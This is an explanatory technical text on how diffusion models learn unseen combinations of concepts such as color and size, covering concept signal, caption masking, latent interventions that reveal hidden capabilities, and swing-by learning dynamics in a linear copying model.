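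Each corner is a small cluster of points because the program varied the shade and size slightly from image to image. The red component of a red circle, for example, could range from 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the green and blue components from 0.1 to 0.3. The conditioning vector encoded the color and size of each circle but not its position.

The concept signal measures how strongly the image responds to a change in one concept while the others stay fixed:

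$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

A diffusion model learns by reducing squared error, which makes a highly visible concept costly to ignore. Suppose that a noisy image could equally well have come from image $x_A$ or image $x_B$, and that the network doesn't yet use the part of the conditioning vector that distinguishes them. Its best guess is the midpoint between the two images, which is wrong by half their difference in either case. Converting this error in the image into an error in the predicted noise gives an avoidable loss of

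$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\cdot\frac{\lVert x_A-x_B\rVert^2}{4}$$

The first factor depends only on the noise level. The second grows with the square of the pixel difference, so the network can reduce its loss most by learning the concept with the largest difference. (This assumes enough noise to hide the difference. With less noise, the network can see the circle's color in the noisy image and has little need for the conditioning vector.)

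Changing an object's color can alter the image more or less than changing its size, as a worked example shows. The example uses an invented disc on a white background, but its colors are ones that Park and colleagues give as examples of weak and strong contrast. The muted pair is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) for red and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for blue, and the vivid pair is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The table gives the sum of the squared changes over all pixels and color channels.

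| Change to a red disc with a radius of 8 pixels | Muted colors | Vivid colors |
|---|---|---|
| Recolor it blue | 16 | 257 |
| Shrink it to a radius of 6 pixels | 77 | 143 |

The disc covers about 201 pixels. Recoloring it in the muted pair changes all of them, but only by 0.2 in each of two channels, a squared change of 0.08 per pixel. Shrinking the disc changes only the 88 pixels at its edge, but they turn from red to white, a squared change of 0.88 each. When the colors are muted, ignoring size therefore produces almost five times as much squared error as ignoring color. The order reverses with the vivid pair because its colors are four times as far apart, which makes the squared difference between them 16 times as large.

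In these experiments, it is more accurate to think of the concept signal as the total pixel difference between a concept's two values, and Park and colleagues plot learning speed against "pixel distance". The definition with a derivative doesn't quite capture the effect of the palette. If $z_i$ is the amount of red in the disc, raising it by 0.01 changes the image equally in both palettes. The palettes differ in the distance between the two colors that occur in training.

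### Changing the contrast

Park and colleagues trained models on several versions of the data, varying either the contrast between red and blue or the size difference between large and small circles. They counted the gradient steps (updates to the network's weights) that a model needed to reach 80 percent accuracy on the held-out small blue circles, and defined learning speed as the inverse of that number. A larger pixel difference made learning faster for both color and size.

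The researchers report that the result did not change qualitatively when they varied the batch size, the learning rate, the width of the network, the scale of its starting weights and other settings. They also added background color as a third concept. Strengthening one concept's signal then had the largest effect on how fast the model learned that concept, but it also changed how fast the model learned the other two.

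A more vivid palette increased the contrast, but it also moved the two inputs further apart, because the conditioning vector contained the color itself. That alone could speed up learning. The simplest example is a model with a single weight, which multiplies the conditioning number to give the output. If the output has to change twice as much, the error doubles, but so does the correction at each step, so the model gets 80 percent of the way in the same number of steps as before. If the two inputs are twice as far apart, it learns four times as fast. A deep network won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the example shows that a larger avoidable loss need not mean faster learning. Labeling the colors 0 and 1 in every palette would separate the two explanations.

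Park and colleagues also widened the range of shades in proportion to the contrast, because a fixed range would have brought the reds and blues closer together in the muted palettes and made it easier for the model to succeed by interpolation or extrapolation. But variety has its own effect on learning. In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified task where a network learns to copy points. The network usually learned the concept with the stronger signal first, but enough variety in the weaker one could reverse the order. The copying task doesn't answer the question about inputs either, because its inputs and outputs are the same numbers.

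It is also unclear whether the concept signal explains why blue appears late in the cube. In the worked example, the pixel difference between vivid red and blue is larger than the difference between the two sizes. If the cube's colors were as vivid, the model should have learned color before size, unless the cube's two sizes were much further apart than the example's.

### The detour to a trained combination

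To follow a model's progress, Park and colleagues repeatedly asked it for small blue circles during training and plotted the results in concept space. The horizontal position of a point shows how strongly the probe classified the images as blue, and the vertical position shows how strongly it classified them as small. Each point averages the probe's probabilities over 32 generated images and five training runs. The corners of the plot therefore stand for the four combinations:

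| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Small | top left (trained) | top right (requested) |
| Large | bottom left (trained) | bottom right (trained) |

The measured paths bent toward one of the trained corners, whereas a model that learned both concepts at the same rate would move diagonally toward the top right. When size had the stronger signal, requests for small blue circles produced images that looked more like small red circles, and when color had the stronger signal, the images looked more like large blue circles. The researchers call this pattern "concept memorization."

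The training data explain this particular error. If a model has learned to use the number for size but not yet the numbers for color, its best output for any small circle is a red one, because every small circle in its training set was red. Likewise, a model that uses only color will draw every blue circle large. Calling this error "memorization" is slightly misleading, since the model doesn't need to store any individual training image to make it.

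After moving toward the trained corner, the path turned sharply toward the requested one. The more unequal the two signals were, the closer the path first came to the trained combination and the longer the model took to generalize. If training stopped before the turn, the model would produce the nearest trained combination when given an unfamiliar request. Models learned trained combinations in the same order, getting the size right first and correcting the color later when the color contrast was weak.

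That similarity is only a partial explanation. A strong size signal can account for why a model learns size before color on its training images, but not for why it then applies what it learned about color from large circles to small ones. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction in a study of relational inference, noting that theories that predict the order of learning from the strength of components in the data concern outputs a network is trained to produce, which don't include the new composition.

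A sharp turn in the path shows that one concept improved after the other, but not that either improved quickly, because the plot has no time axis. Park and colleagues believe that the turn marks the moment when the model becomes able to vary color and size separately, and they support this by intervening on partly trained models. They point out that neither the training loss nor the accuracy on whole combinations reveals this moment. Finding it in concept space requires knowing the relevant concepts in advance and having a reliable probe for each.

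A sharp turn in a model's learning path was not always followed by success on the held-out combinations. In the experiment with background color, the training set contained one basic combination and three others that each changed a single concept. When object color had the strongest signal, the model eventually generated the held-out combinations, although the one that changed all three concepts took a long time. When size had the strongest signal, two held-out combinations were still wrong after 80,000 gradient steps. The paths still had sharp turns, which the researchers attribute to the model learning background color.

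Experiments on photographs gave similar but less complete results. Park and colleagues trained a model on celebrity faces of smiling men, unsmiling men and unsmiling women, then prompted it to generate smiling women. Its outputs first moved toward unsmiling women and later toward smiling ones, but gains in one concept came with losses in the other. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model learned to generalize. According to the main text it did, but according to the appendix it had not fully done so after two million steps.

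The labels for gender and smiling used the same numerical code, so a wider gap between inputs cannot explain why the model learned gender first. The researchers expected gender to have the stronger signal, which seems likely, since gender affects more of the face than a smile does. But they could not calculate either signal, because the photographs did not come from a known program.

### An equation that traces the curves

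Park and colleagues also wrote down equations whose solutions resemble the measured paths. Let $z_1$ be how blue the generated images are and $z_2$ how small they are, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a request for a small blue circle when size has the stronger signal, the equations amount to

$$\frac{d\mathbf{z}}{dt}=-\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}L,\qquad L=\frac{1}{2a}\bigl(d(t)-z_1\bigr)^2+\frac{a}{2}\bigl(1-z_2\bigr)^2$$

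$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-\hat t)}}$$

The function $L$ works like an energy. It is bowl-shaped over the plane of color and size, and the model's position moves downhill toward the lowest point, $(d(t), 1)$. Early in training, $d(t)$ is close to 0, so the lowest point is at the small red circle. Around time $\hat t$, it moves to the small blue circle.

Taking the gradient gives a separate equation for each concept:

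$$\frac{dz_1}{dt}=\frac{d(t)-z_1}{a},\qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt}=a\,(1-z_2)$$

The constant $a$ depends on the difference between the two signals. If $a = 2$, size closes the gap to its target at four times the rate of color, so the path rises toward the small red circle and then bends right, as in the experiment. When color has the stronger signal, it closes its gap faster than size does, and the path moves right before bending upward.

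The published formula assigns these two cases the other way round, giving the moving target $d(t)$ to the concept with the stronger signal. This appears to be a slip. With the paper's choice of starting points, the stronger concept's target is correct from the beginning, so it would never move and the path would not have this turn. Swapping the cases, as above, restores the turn.

Park and colleagues call this a phenomenological model, meaning it describes the behavior without deriving it from how the network learns. It leaves out the images, the network's weights and the diffusion loss. The researchers built both the detour to a trained combination and the time of the turn into the equations, so the equations can't explain either. The resemblance is also weak support for their hypothesis that the diffusion model undergoes a phase change, an abrupt change in its abilities, at the turn, because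 the turn was built in and a smoothly moving target is enough to bend the path in the equations.

### Captions that leave out the obvious

The conditioning vectors in these experiments always specified both color and size, but people writing real captions tend to leave out what they take for granted. They usually call a red strawberry just a strawberry. Park and colleagues give an example where PixArt-α, a text-to-image model from 2023, drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. They suggest that such a model has trouble separating the color from the fruit unless its training data includes captions that say "red strawberry" or pictures of strawberries in other colors.

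The researchers imitated this situation with shapes. The training set contained 1,000 images each of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, while blue triangles were held out. The researchers masked the word "red" in a random share of the red-triangle captions, from 0 to 100 percent, so that those captions no longer stated the color. The images stayed the same, and the test prompt always specified both "blue" and "triangle".

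With no masking, the model learned to draw blue triangles. As the share of masked captions rose, it needed more gradient steps to reach 80 percent accuracy, and the color of the triangles it drew shifted from blue through purple to red. With every caption masked, it drew only red triangles.

This happens because of how the images are captioned. When the captions are complete, those for red triangles and red circles differ only in the shape word, so the model has no reason to connect that word with color. When all the captions for triangles omit color, the red triangles are labeled only "triangle", and the model can reduce its loss just as well by treating that word as meaning "red triangle". This resembles the earlier experiment with the small blue triangle, where one number could mean either "small" or "small and triangular".

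The experiment also shows that the concept signal does not fully explain learning speed. The signal depends only on how the drawing program turns concept values into pixels, so masking captions doesn't change it, yet masking slowed learning. Fast learning therefore requires a concept to be both visible in the image and identifiable from the conditioning vector, and the concept signal measures only visibility.

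Park and colleagues describe the color shift with another energy function, in which $z_1$ is now color, $z_2$ is shape, and $\alpha$ is the percentage of masked captions:

$$L=\bigl((1-s\alpha)-z_1\bigr)^2+\bigl(1-z_2\bigr)^2$$

With the chosen value of $s = 0.01$, the target for color falls in a straight line from 1 (blue) with no masking to 0 (red) with full masking, so it is halfway between the two at 50 percent. The straight line is an assumption, and individual training runs did not follow it closely. Of five models trained with half of the captions masked, three still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000 steps and two did not. The formula gives all five the same target because it depends only on the masking percentage. In these models, too, a stronger-than-normal color input produced blue triangles before ordinary requests reliably did.

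The analogy suggests that missing color words in captions may cause the strawberry error, but it doesn't prove this. Yellow strawberries are also rare in photographs, and the model's text encoder may blur the color and the fruit together. The synthetic experiment rules out differences in rarity, because blue triangles were absent from the training images at every level of masking and only the captions varied. It shows that missing color words are enough to cause the error in a small model. It also suggests that writing the obvious color into captions is worth trying in larger models, since this doesn't require pictures of the unusual color.

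## Abilities that latent interventions reveal before prompts do

Park and colleagues suspected that a model becomes able to vary color and size separately when its path through concept space turns sharply. At that point it still draws the wrong picture when prompted for a small blue circle, but a different way of asking might produce the right one. To test this, they saved copies of the model (checkpoints) throughout training and requested small blue circles from each copy in several ways. The model they chose was trained on muted colors and tended to get the size right before the color.

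### Three ways to request a small blue circle

The ordinary prompt gives the model the kind of numbers it received in training. In this case, they specified a small size and a muted blue, with red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

An exaggerated prompt keeps the small size but asks for a more vivid blue. Park and colleagues call this overprompting and used four such blues, from the mildest (0.35 red, 0.35 green, 0.65 blue) to the most vivid (0.05 red, 0.05 green, 0.95 blue). They scored these four colors and the ordinary blue, then reported the highest of the five accuracies, so the score for exaggerated prompts can't fall below the ordinary prompt's score on the same images.

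The latent intervention changes the request inside the network. A small embedding network turns the conditioning numbers into a longer list of numbers, $e$, which the U-Net uses while it removes noise. The researchers embedded the most vivid of the blues above to get a direction for "blue", and a large size to get a direction for "large". Projecting $e$ onto these two directions gives the blue part and the large part of the request. They then strengthened the blue part and weakened the large part:

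$$e' = e + \alpha\, e_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, e_{\text{large}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 doubles the blue part, and setting $\beta$ to 1 removes the large part. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 4 for $\alpha$ and from 0.1 to 1 for $\beta$. Neither this intervention nor the exaggerated prompt changes the model's weights.

### What each method produced

Park and colleagues trained the model five times from different random starts. With the ordinary prompt, some models drew small blue circles with almost perfect accuracy after about 8,000 gradient steps, while others never did. With exaggerated prompts or latent interventions, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps onward, which was also when the path turned.

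Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) wrote in an earlier workshop paper, *Hidden Learning Dynamics of Capability Before Behavior in Diffusion Models*, that a model can have the capability "long before" it shows the behavior. In the successful runs, the delay was about 2,000 steps, a quarter of the steps the ordinary prompt needed. In the unsuccessful runs, the ordinary prompt never caught up.

The models trained with half of the red-triangle captions masked showed a similar delay. Three of them still failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, but exaggerating the color produced blue triangles with 100 percent accuracy after about 1,000 steps.

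Guidance, a common sampling method that strengthens a prompt's effect, helped the model generate small blue circles only after the turn, and the turn remained sharp at every strength of guidance. Park and colleagues argue that if the model had acquired the ability gradually, strong guidance should have made the sharp turn disappear. But guidance strengthens a prompt's effect even when that effect is wrong. As long as a prompt for a small blue circle pushes the model toward small red circles, more guidance should push it further that way. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the ability developed suddenly.

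The researchers also put the final checkpoint's embedding network into earlier checkpoints and left the U-Net unchanged. In some of the five runs, but not the others, the ordinary prompt then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. According to the main text, this patching works when the final model responds to the ordinary prompt. This makes sense, because an embedding network that never learned to encode the request properly can't make an earlier model respond to it.

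### Competence and performance

Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns a new combination in two phases. It first learns to combine the concepts internally. At this stage the capability is hidden, meaning that an intervention can elicit the right picture but the ordinary prompt still fails. Later the model learns to connect the ordinary conditioning numbers to this capability. The successful cases of embedding patching fit this account well, since they suggest that the U-Net could use a well-encoded request before the model's own embedding network could provide one.

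The account rests on a distinction from cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a particular situation). For example, a bilingual person who normally speaks only one language is still competent in the other. Park and colleagues also cite language models that did poorly on several tasks in a large benchmark until other researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning step by step, which showed that the models had been capable of more than the original test indicated.

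Applying the distinction to a neural network requires a limit on what counts as eliciting an ability. Park and colleagues define a capability by the images a model can produce, without requiring any particular form of prompt. Taken literally, this definition would let an experimenter insert the activations for a finished small blue circle into the network's last layer and credit the model with drawing it. An intervention is good evidence of competence only if the model still has to do most of the computation that produces the image.

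### Women with hats

The longest delay occurred on photographs of celebrity faces. Park and colleagues trained the same kind of network on these photographs at 64 by 64 pixels for two million steps, which took about a day on one GPU. They ran two experiments, one on gender and smiling and the other on gender and hats.

The researchers report an intervention only for the hat experiment, in which the held-out combination was women wearing hats. A latent intervention produced women with hats, and its accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. When prompted for the same combination, the model still drew mostly women without hats at two million steps, about 1.5 million steps later. Further training may therefore not be enough to make an ability available through prompts.

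The hat experiment uses photographs and is less well controlled than the circle experiment. The drawing program guarantees that the training set contains no small blue circles, but excluding women with hats depends on accurate labels. If some women labeled as hatless were wearing hats, the intervention may only have recovered a combination the model had learned from examples.

### Reveal or supply?

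The same interventions failed on checkpoints from before about 6,000 steps, which is the best evidence that they reveal an ability rather than create it. If pushing the request toward blue were enough to produce a small blue circle, it should have worked on those checkpoints too, so something in the network must have changed.

The latent intervention also adds very little information. Its two directions come from the model's own embedding network, and the experimenter adjusts only two numbers, without using any pictures of small blue circles. Embedding patching adds much more, because the final embedding network has learned from all the later training steps. Successful patching therefore shows what the early U-Net can do with a better encoding of the request, but not that the early model as a whole already had the ability.

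These arguments support the claim that the network had learned something useful by 6,000 steps, but they don't establish that learning happens in two phases, because one gradual change could produce the same results. Suppose the model, when drawing small circles, shifts their color from red toward blue by only a fraction $g$ of the requested amount. Measured by the change in the red and blue channels, the most vivid blue is 2.75 times as far from the muted red (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) as the ordinary blue is. On a scale where red is 0 and the ordinary blue is 1, the model draws a color at $g$ for the ordinary prompt and at $2.75g$ for the most exaggerated one. The color probe must choose between red and blue, so suppose it switches at 0.5.

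| Response ($g$) | Color drawn for the ordinary prompt | Color drawn for the most exaggerated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 (red) | 0.28 (red) |
| 0.3 | 0.30 (red) | 0.83 (blue) |
| 0.6 | 0.60 (blue) | 1.65 (blue) |

The exaggerated prompt starts to work when $g$ passes 0.18, and the ordinary prompt when $g$ passes 0.5. If $g$ reached these values at about 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the scores would follow the reported pattern, including the failure of both prompts before 6,000 steps. In a run where $g$ leveled off at 0.3, the ordinary prompt would never work. The purple triangles from the models with masked captions show that a model's response to a color request can be partial. On this account, the model at 6,000 steps responds only weakly to color, exaggeration makes up for that weakness, and the later improvement comes from the same learning continuing.

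The early checkpoints could distinguish the two accounts. If $g$ grows gradually, an exaggerated prompt should make small circles slightly less red even at 4,000 steps, when the probe still classifies them as red. If the ability appears suddenly, exaggeration should have almost no effect on color until shortly before 6,000 steps. For the interventions, Park and colleagues report accuracy on whole combinations, a measure that would hide such a change in hue.

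They also point out that different methods start to work at the same time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the latent intervention takes its "blue" direction from the same vivid color as the strongest exaggerated prompt, and both methods mostly make the request bluer. The direction may not be purely blue, since the embedding of a single color also contains whatever all requests have in common. Subtracting the embedding of red would have removed much of what they share.

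*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning, sets a higher standard for claims about how a network produces a behavior. Strong evidence requires showing that an intervention restores the behavior, removing the component destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The book also recommends control interventions on unrelated parts of the network. Park and colleagues restored the behavior and repeated the result with different random starts and color contrasts. Pushing by the same amount in a random direction would be a useful control. Putting an embedding network from early in training into a fully trained model would test whether the ordinary prompt stops working, as the two-phase account predicts.

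Such checks matter because pushing a diffusion model along a direction can change the color of its pictures even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to control color. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that this kind of illusion is common in experiments that replace part of a network's activations to find where it represents a feature.

Park and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that no way of prompting can produce the held-out combination before the transition. Failures show only that the methods tried so far don't elicit an ability, even though a single success can show that a model has it. A more flexible intervention might have worked before 6,000 steps.

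### Steering finished models

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used more flexible interventions in their experiments with two overlapping shapes. For each target, they fitted a steering vector to pictures of that target and added it either to the encoded prompt or to the narrowest layer of the U-Net. The vector for the encoded prompt had 5,120 adjustable numbers, compared with two in the latent intervention on circles. The extra flexibility makes it much harder to rule out that the vector supplied part of the ability. They also tested finished models instead of checkpoints saved during training, so their results can't confirm when a hidden ability appears.

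Their results do support the broader claim that prompts can understate what a model can do. When blue and circle always occurred together in the rear shape during training, steering separated them with moderately high accuracy, although prompts had failed to do so. In models trained on faces where hats and gender were strongly linked, women with hats were also consistently easier to obtain by steering than by prompting.

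The advantage disappeared when the training data were more complete. With only the target combination missing from the 54 possible ones, accuracy was generally high, and the ordinary prompt did best. A lasting gap between prompting and steering is therefore not an inevitable result of holding out a combination. It seems to depend on how well the other training images separate the concepts. (A finished model can't show whether there was a temporary gap earlier in training.)

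Even the fitted vectors couldn't produce every missing ability. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed one concept from all the captions, such as the color of the rear shape, steering produced the requested value only slightly more often than chance. In the face experiment, accuracy was about 50 percent when the captions left out either gender or hats, and about 25 percent when they left out both. This happened even though the researchers had fitted the vectors to correct pictures and the training images contained all the requested values. In the shape experiment where Park and colleagues used exaggerated prompts, the model could still learn color words from the captions, because half of the captions for red triangles and all the captions for circles named the color.

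*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) assumes that trained diffusion models already contain what they need for unseen combinations. Its method uses a model's learned scores to find regions where noisy images are especially probable, turns these regions into simple local models, and multiplies the local models to guide sampling toward a new combination. The reported results support the view that the diffusion model has learned reusable parts. But the method itself performs the multiplication, so its success doesn't show that the network could combine the parts on its own.

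### How this differs from grokking

In grokking, a network quickly fits its training examples but fails on held-out examples for a long time, then abruptly succeeds on them too. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the late success on small blue circles looks similar, but they point out two differences. Small blue circles come from outside the training distribution, while grokking experiments usually draw test examples from within it. Latent interventions on the circle model also began to work suddenly, but researchers who looked inside grokking networks found gradual progress before the jump in accuracy.

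Both differences are less clear than they sound. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park (a different Park) and colleagues (2026) produced grokking in a small diffusion transformer. They gave the model pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22, and trained it to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23, where the count starts again at 0 after 22. They trained it on 90 percent of the pairs, and whenever they held out a pair, they also held out its reverse. Accuracy on the training pairs rose quickly, while accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near chance for a long time before jumping to almost 100 percent.

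Like the small blue circle, each held-out pair was a new combination of familiar parts. The two cases differ mainly in how much the training data covered. Each number appeared in training with about 20 different partners on average, whereas every blue circle was large and every small circle was red. The arithmetic model also had to learn a rule for addition, while the circle model only had to keep size and color independent.

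A different problem with comparing sudden and gradual change is that the measurements are not alike. The evidence that grokking is gradual comes from measures of the network's internal state. Park and colleagues instead measured how many images were correct under an intervention, and that number can jump even if the internal state changes smoothly. Their workshop paper suggested measuring how well the embedding separates the concepts, and tracking that measure across checkpoints would give a fairer comparison.

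## Why progress on an unseen combination can reverse during training

Park and colleagues' energy function reproduces the detour toward a trained combination only because they built it in. Yang and colleagues looked for a learning problem that was simple enough to solve by hand and in which gradient descent would produce the detour without it being built in. They found one in the copying task, which they call structured identity mapping. Their analysis of it led to the new prediction that a network can make progress on an unseen combination, lose some of that progress, and then recover.

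### A task of copying points

The network receives a point, a list of $d$ numbers, and must return it unchanged. The training points form $s$ Gaussian clusters, one on each of the first $s$ coordinate axes, and the center of cluster $p$ lies at a distance $\mu_p$ from the origin. The test point is the sum of the cluster centers. With two clusters, the task matches the experiment on color and size as follows.

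| Copying task | Image experiment |
|---|---|
| Cluster at $(0, 0)$, which is optional | Large red circles |
| Cluster at $(\mu_1, 0)$ | Large blue circles |
| Cluster at $(0, \mu_2)$ | Small red circles |
| Test point $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ | Small blue circle (held out) |
| Distance $\mu_p$ | Concept signal |
| Spread $\sigma_p$ along axis $p$ | Variety of shades or sizes |

All clusters have the same spread along a given axis, so $\sigma_1$ measures how much the shade varies within the red circles and within the blue ones. If $d$ is larger than $s$, the remaining axes have no cluster and no spread.

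Copying represents the whole process from request to probe, because when an ideal image generator is asked for a certain color and size, an ideal probe finds exactly those values in the picture. This abstraction leaves out the pixels, the noise, the denoising steps and the need to learn what the conditioning numbers mean.

### What one layer can explain

The simplest network for this task multiplies its input by a square matrix $W$. The weight $w_{kp}$ sets how much of input coordinate $p$ goes into output coordinate $k$, so perfect copying means that $W$ is the identity matrix. The training loss is half the average squared distance between output and input. No cluster center is away from zero on two axes at once, so the coordinates are uncorrelated, and with plenty of data the loss depends on the training points only through the average square of each coordinate:

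$$a_p = \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\mu_p^2}{s}$$

Every training point contributes the spread, but only the points in cluster $p$, a fraction $1/s$ of the total, contribute the distance.

Gradient descent with very small steps then changes each weight according to

$$\frac{dw_{kp}}{dt} = a_p\,(\delta_{kp} - w_{kp})$$

where $\delta_{kp}$ is 1 if $k = p$ and 0 otherwise. Each weight closes the gap to its target at a constant rate, regardless of what the other weights do. Solving the equation and feeding in the test point gives output coordinate $k$:

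$$\mu_k\left(1-e^{-a_k t}\right) + \sum_{p=1}^{s} w_{kp}(0)\,\mu_p\,e^{-a_p t}$$

The second term is left over from the random starting weights. If those weights are small, the term has little effect, and each coordinate approaches its target as $1-e^{-a_k t}$.

For two clusters at distances of 1 and 2, with a spread of 0.05 along both axes, $a_1 = 0.0025 + 0.5 = 0.5025$ and $a_2 = 0.0025 + 2 = 2.0025$. A coordinate reaches 90 percent of its target at time $\ln(10)/a_p$, which is about 4.6 for the weak concept and 1.15 for the strong one. Doubling the distance therefore makes learning almost four times as fast, which is consistent with the earlier finding that models learn the more visible concept first. Under this formula, progress also slows toward the end, since getting from 90 to 99 percent takes as long as getting from 0 to 90.

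Variety can compensate for a weak signal because the rate depends on the sum of $\sigma_p^2$ and $\mu_p^2/s$. To overtake the strong concept in this example, the weak one needs $\sigma_1^2 > 2.0025 - 0.5$, a spread of about 1.23, which is more than the weak cluster's distance from the origin. The strong cluster has the same spread along the first axis, so the test point $(1, 2)$ lies only 0.8 standard deviations from that cluster's center. Variety therefore reverses the order here by making the held-out combination resemble an ordinary training example. When the signals are closer, a smaller spread is enough. With distances of 1 and 1.1, the weak concept needs a spread of only 0.33, and the test point stays about three standard deviations from the stronger cluster's center.

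The one-layer network cannot account for the reversal. When training starts from small weights, every coordinate of the output rises steadily to its target, so the error at the test point only falls. This holds even when the output follows a curved path because one coordinate rises faster than the other.

### How a second layer produces the reversal

Yang and colleagues therefore analyzed a network with two linear layers that share their weights:

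$$f(x) = UU^\top x$$

It still multiplies the input by a matrix, $W = UU^\top$, and can represent the same perfect solution. The difference is in how it learns. The weight $w_{ij}$ is now the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $U$, so gradient descent can't adjust one weight without disturbing others. For two coordinates, their equations reduce to

$$\frac{dw_{11}}{dt} = 2a_1 w_{11}(1-w_{11}) - (a_1+a_2)\,w_{12}^2$$

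$$\frac{dw_{22}}{dt} = 2a_2 w_{22}(1-w_{22}) - (a_1+a_2)\,w_{12}^2$$

$$\frac{dw_{12}}{dt} = w_{12}\left[(a_1+a_2) - \frac{3a_1+a_2}{2}\,w_{11} - \frac{a_1+3a_2}{2}\,w_{22}\right]$$

Training should bring the diagonal weights $w_{11}$ and $w_{22}$ to 1 and the cross weight $w_{12}$, which mixes the two coordinates, to 0.

The table below gives a numerical solution of these equations for the same two clusters. In this invented example, both diagonal weights start at 0.01 and the cross weight at 0.009. The target output is $(1, 2)$, and the error is the squared distance from it.

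| Time | $w_{22}$ (strong) | $w_{12}$ (cross) | $w_{11}$ (weak) | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.01 | (0.03, 0.03) | 4.83 |
| 1.7 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.02 | (0.21, 1.88) | 0.63 |
| 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | (0.11, 2.03) | 0.79 |
| 8.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | (0.90, 2.00) | 0.01 |

At first all the weights are tiny, so the products of weights in the equations are negligible and each weight grows exponentially. The strong diagonal weight grows at a rate of $2a_2$, the cross weight at $a_1 + a_2$ and the weak diagonal weight at $2a_1$. The cross weight should be zero, but it grows because gradient descent is lengthening both rows of $U$, and the dot product of two rows grows with their lengths. This error helps on the test point because the cross weight adds part of the large second coordinate to the first, which moves the first in the right direction before the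 network has learned much about the weak concept. Yang and colleagues call this an "illusion of generalizing."

Once the strong diagonal weight is large, the same leak increases the training loss, because it also puts a false first coordinate into the copies of the strong cluster. The bracket in the third equation turns negative when $w_{22}$ passes about 0.77, and the cross weight starts to shrink. The first output coordinate falls from about 0.22 to 0.11, and the output turns toward the center of the strong cluster at $(0, 2)$. This corresponds to drawing a small red circle when asked for a small blue one. The error at the test point rises from 0.63 to 0.79.

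Meanwhile, the weak diagonal weight has hardly grown, because the term with $w_{12}^2$ cancels most of its growth. As the cross weight shrinks, so does this term, and the weak weight grows to 1, bringing the output to the test point. Yang and colleagues named the whole path swing-by dynamics. With more concepts, the cycle can repeat, as each diagonal weight in turn suppresses its cross weights and allows the next diagonal weight to grow.

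The reversal depends on the sign the cross weight happens to have at the start. If the cross weight begins at −0.009 instead of 0.009, the equations give the same curves, except that the cross weight's sign is flipped. The first coordinate then moves away from its target, down to about −0.18, before it recovers, but the error never rises, so there is no reversal.

Some starting weights can also leave the network permanently stuck. If all the weights begin at exactly 0.01, the two rows of $U$ are identical, gradient descent keeps them parallel, and the output stays at $(0, 2)$. This case is extreme, but Yang and colleagues show a milder one with three clusters, where the network ended up with two of the three coordinates right and the third missing. They trace such failures to a cross weight that starts too large, or to signals too similar for the stronger concept to suppress that weight in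 time.

### What linearity takes for granted

The network is linear and the test point is the sum of the cluster centers, so the network's error at the test point is exactly the sum of its errors at those centers. Once it copies every training cluster, it must copy the unseen combination too. The theory can predict when a network will generalize, but it assumes that the network eventually will. The model that drew triangles instead of small circles shows that this assumption can fail in a real diffusion model.

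During the turn toward the strong cluster, the linear model has not yet fitted the training distribution, although Yang and colleagues describe the network at this stage as memorizing it. At time 3.4 in the example, the model copies the strong cluster almost perfectly but returns about $(0.06, 0.03)$ for the center of the weak one, which should be $(1, 0)$. It has learned one concept and not the other, for both trained and unseen points. This agrees with Park and colleagues' observation that models get the size right before the color on trained combinations as well.

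The order by concept distance, which Yang and colleagues reproduced with four clusters and a nonlinear network, raises a related difficulty. The one-layer model produces this order almost automatically, because adding a concept to the test point can only add another error to the total. But in that model, as in the toy model of separate abilities, a concept becomes available in all combinations at once, which the cube experiment contradicts.

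### Depth and dimension

In the copying task experiments, one-layer networks followed smooth curves on points with 64 coordinates, as the theory predicts. Networks with four linear layers clearly turned back when the points had only 2 coordinates. With 64 coordinates, the error at the test point fell more slowly for a while but did not rise. Two-layer networks with the nonlinear activation ReLU took more irregular paths, but signal and variety still controlled the order of learning.

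Yang and colleagues give two reasons why more dimensions weaken the effect. First, with few coordinates, the relevant cross weights have a good chance of all starting positive. Second, the misleading cross weights start smaller relative to the diagonal weights as the hidden layer gets wider. If the entries of $U$ are random, a diagonal weight is a sum of squares and grows in proportion to the width, whereas the positive and negative products in a cross weight largely cancel. A typical cross weight is therefore smaller than a diagonal one by a factor of the square root of the width, which is only 1.7 for a width of 3 but 8 for a width of 64.

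Error curves also fell three times with three clusters and four times with four, but producing them required careful choices of the signal strengths and random seed. These results confirm that the theory correctly describes its own model, but not that such curves are common.

Discarding all training points within a certain distance of the test point removed only a few points and barely changed the paths, so stray points nearby are unlikely to have caused the effect.

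### How this differs from double descent

An error curve that falls, rises and falls again resembles epoch-wise double descent, a pattern that researchers had already found in image classifiers. Labeling errors in the training data contribute heavily to the pattern in classifiers. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), networks of every size improved steadily on the test images when trained on clean labels, while wide networks trained with a tenth of the labels randomized showed a strong second descent. Heckel and Yilmaz propose in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) that different parts of what a network learns have U-shaped error curves that reach their minima at different times, and that these curves add up to one with two descents.

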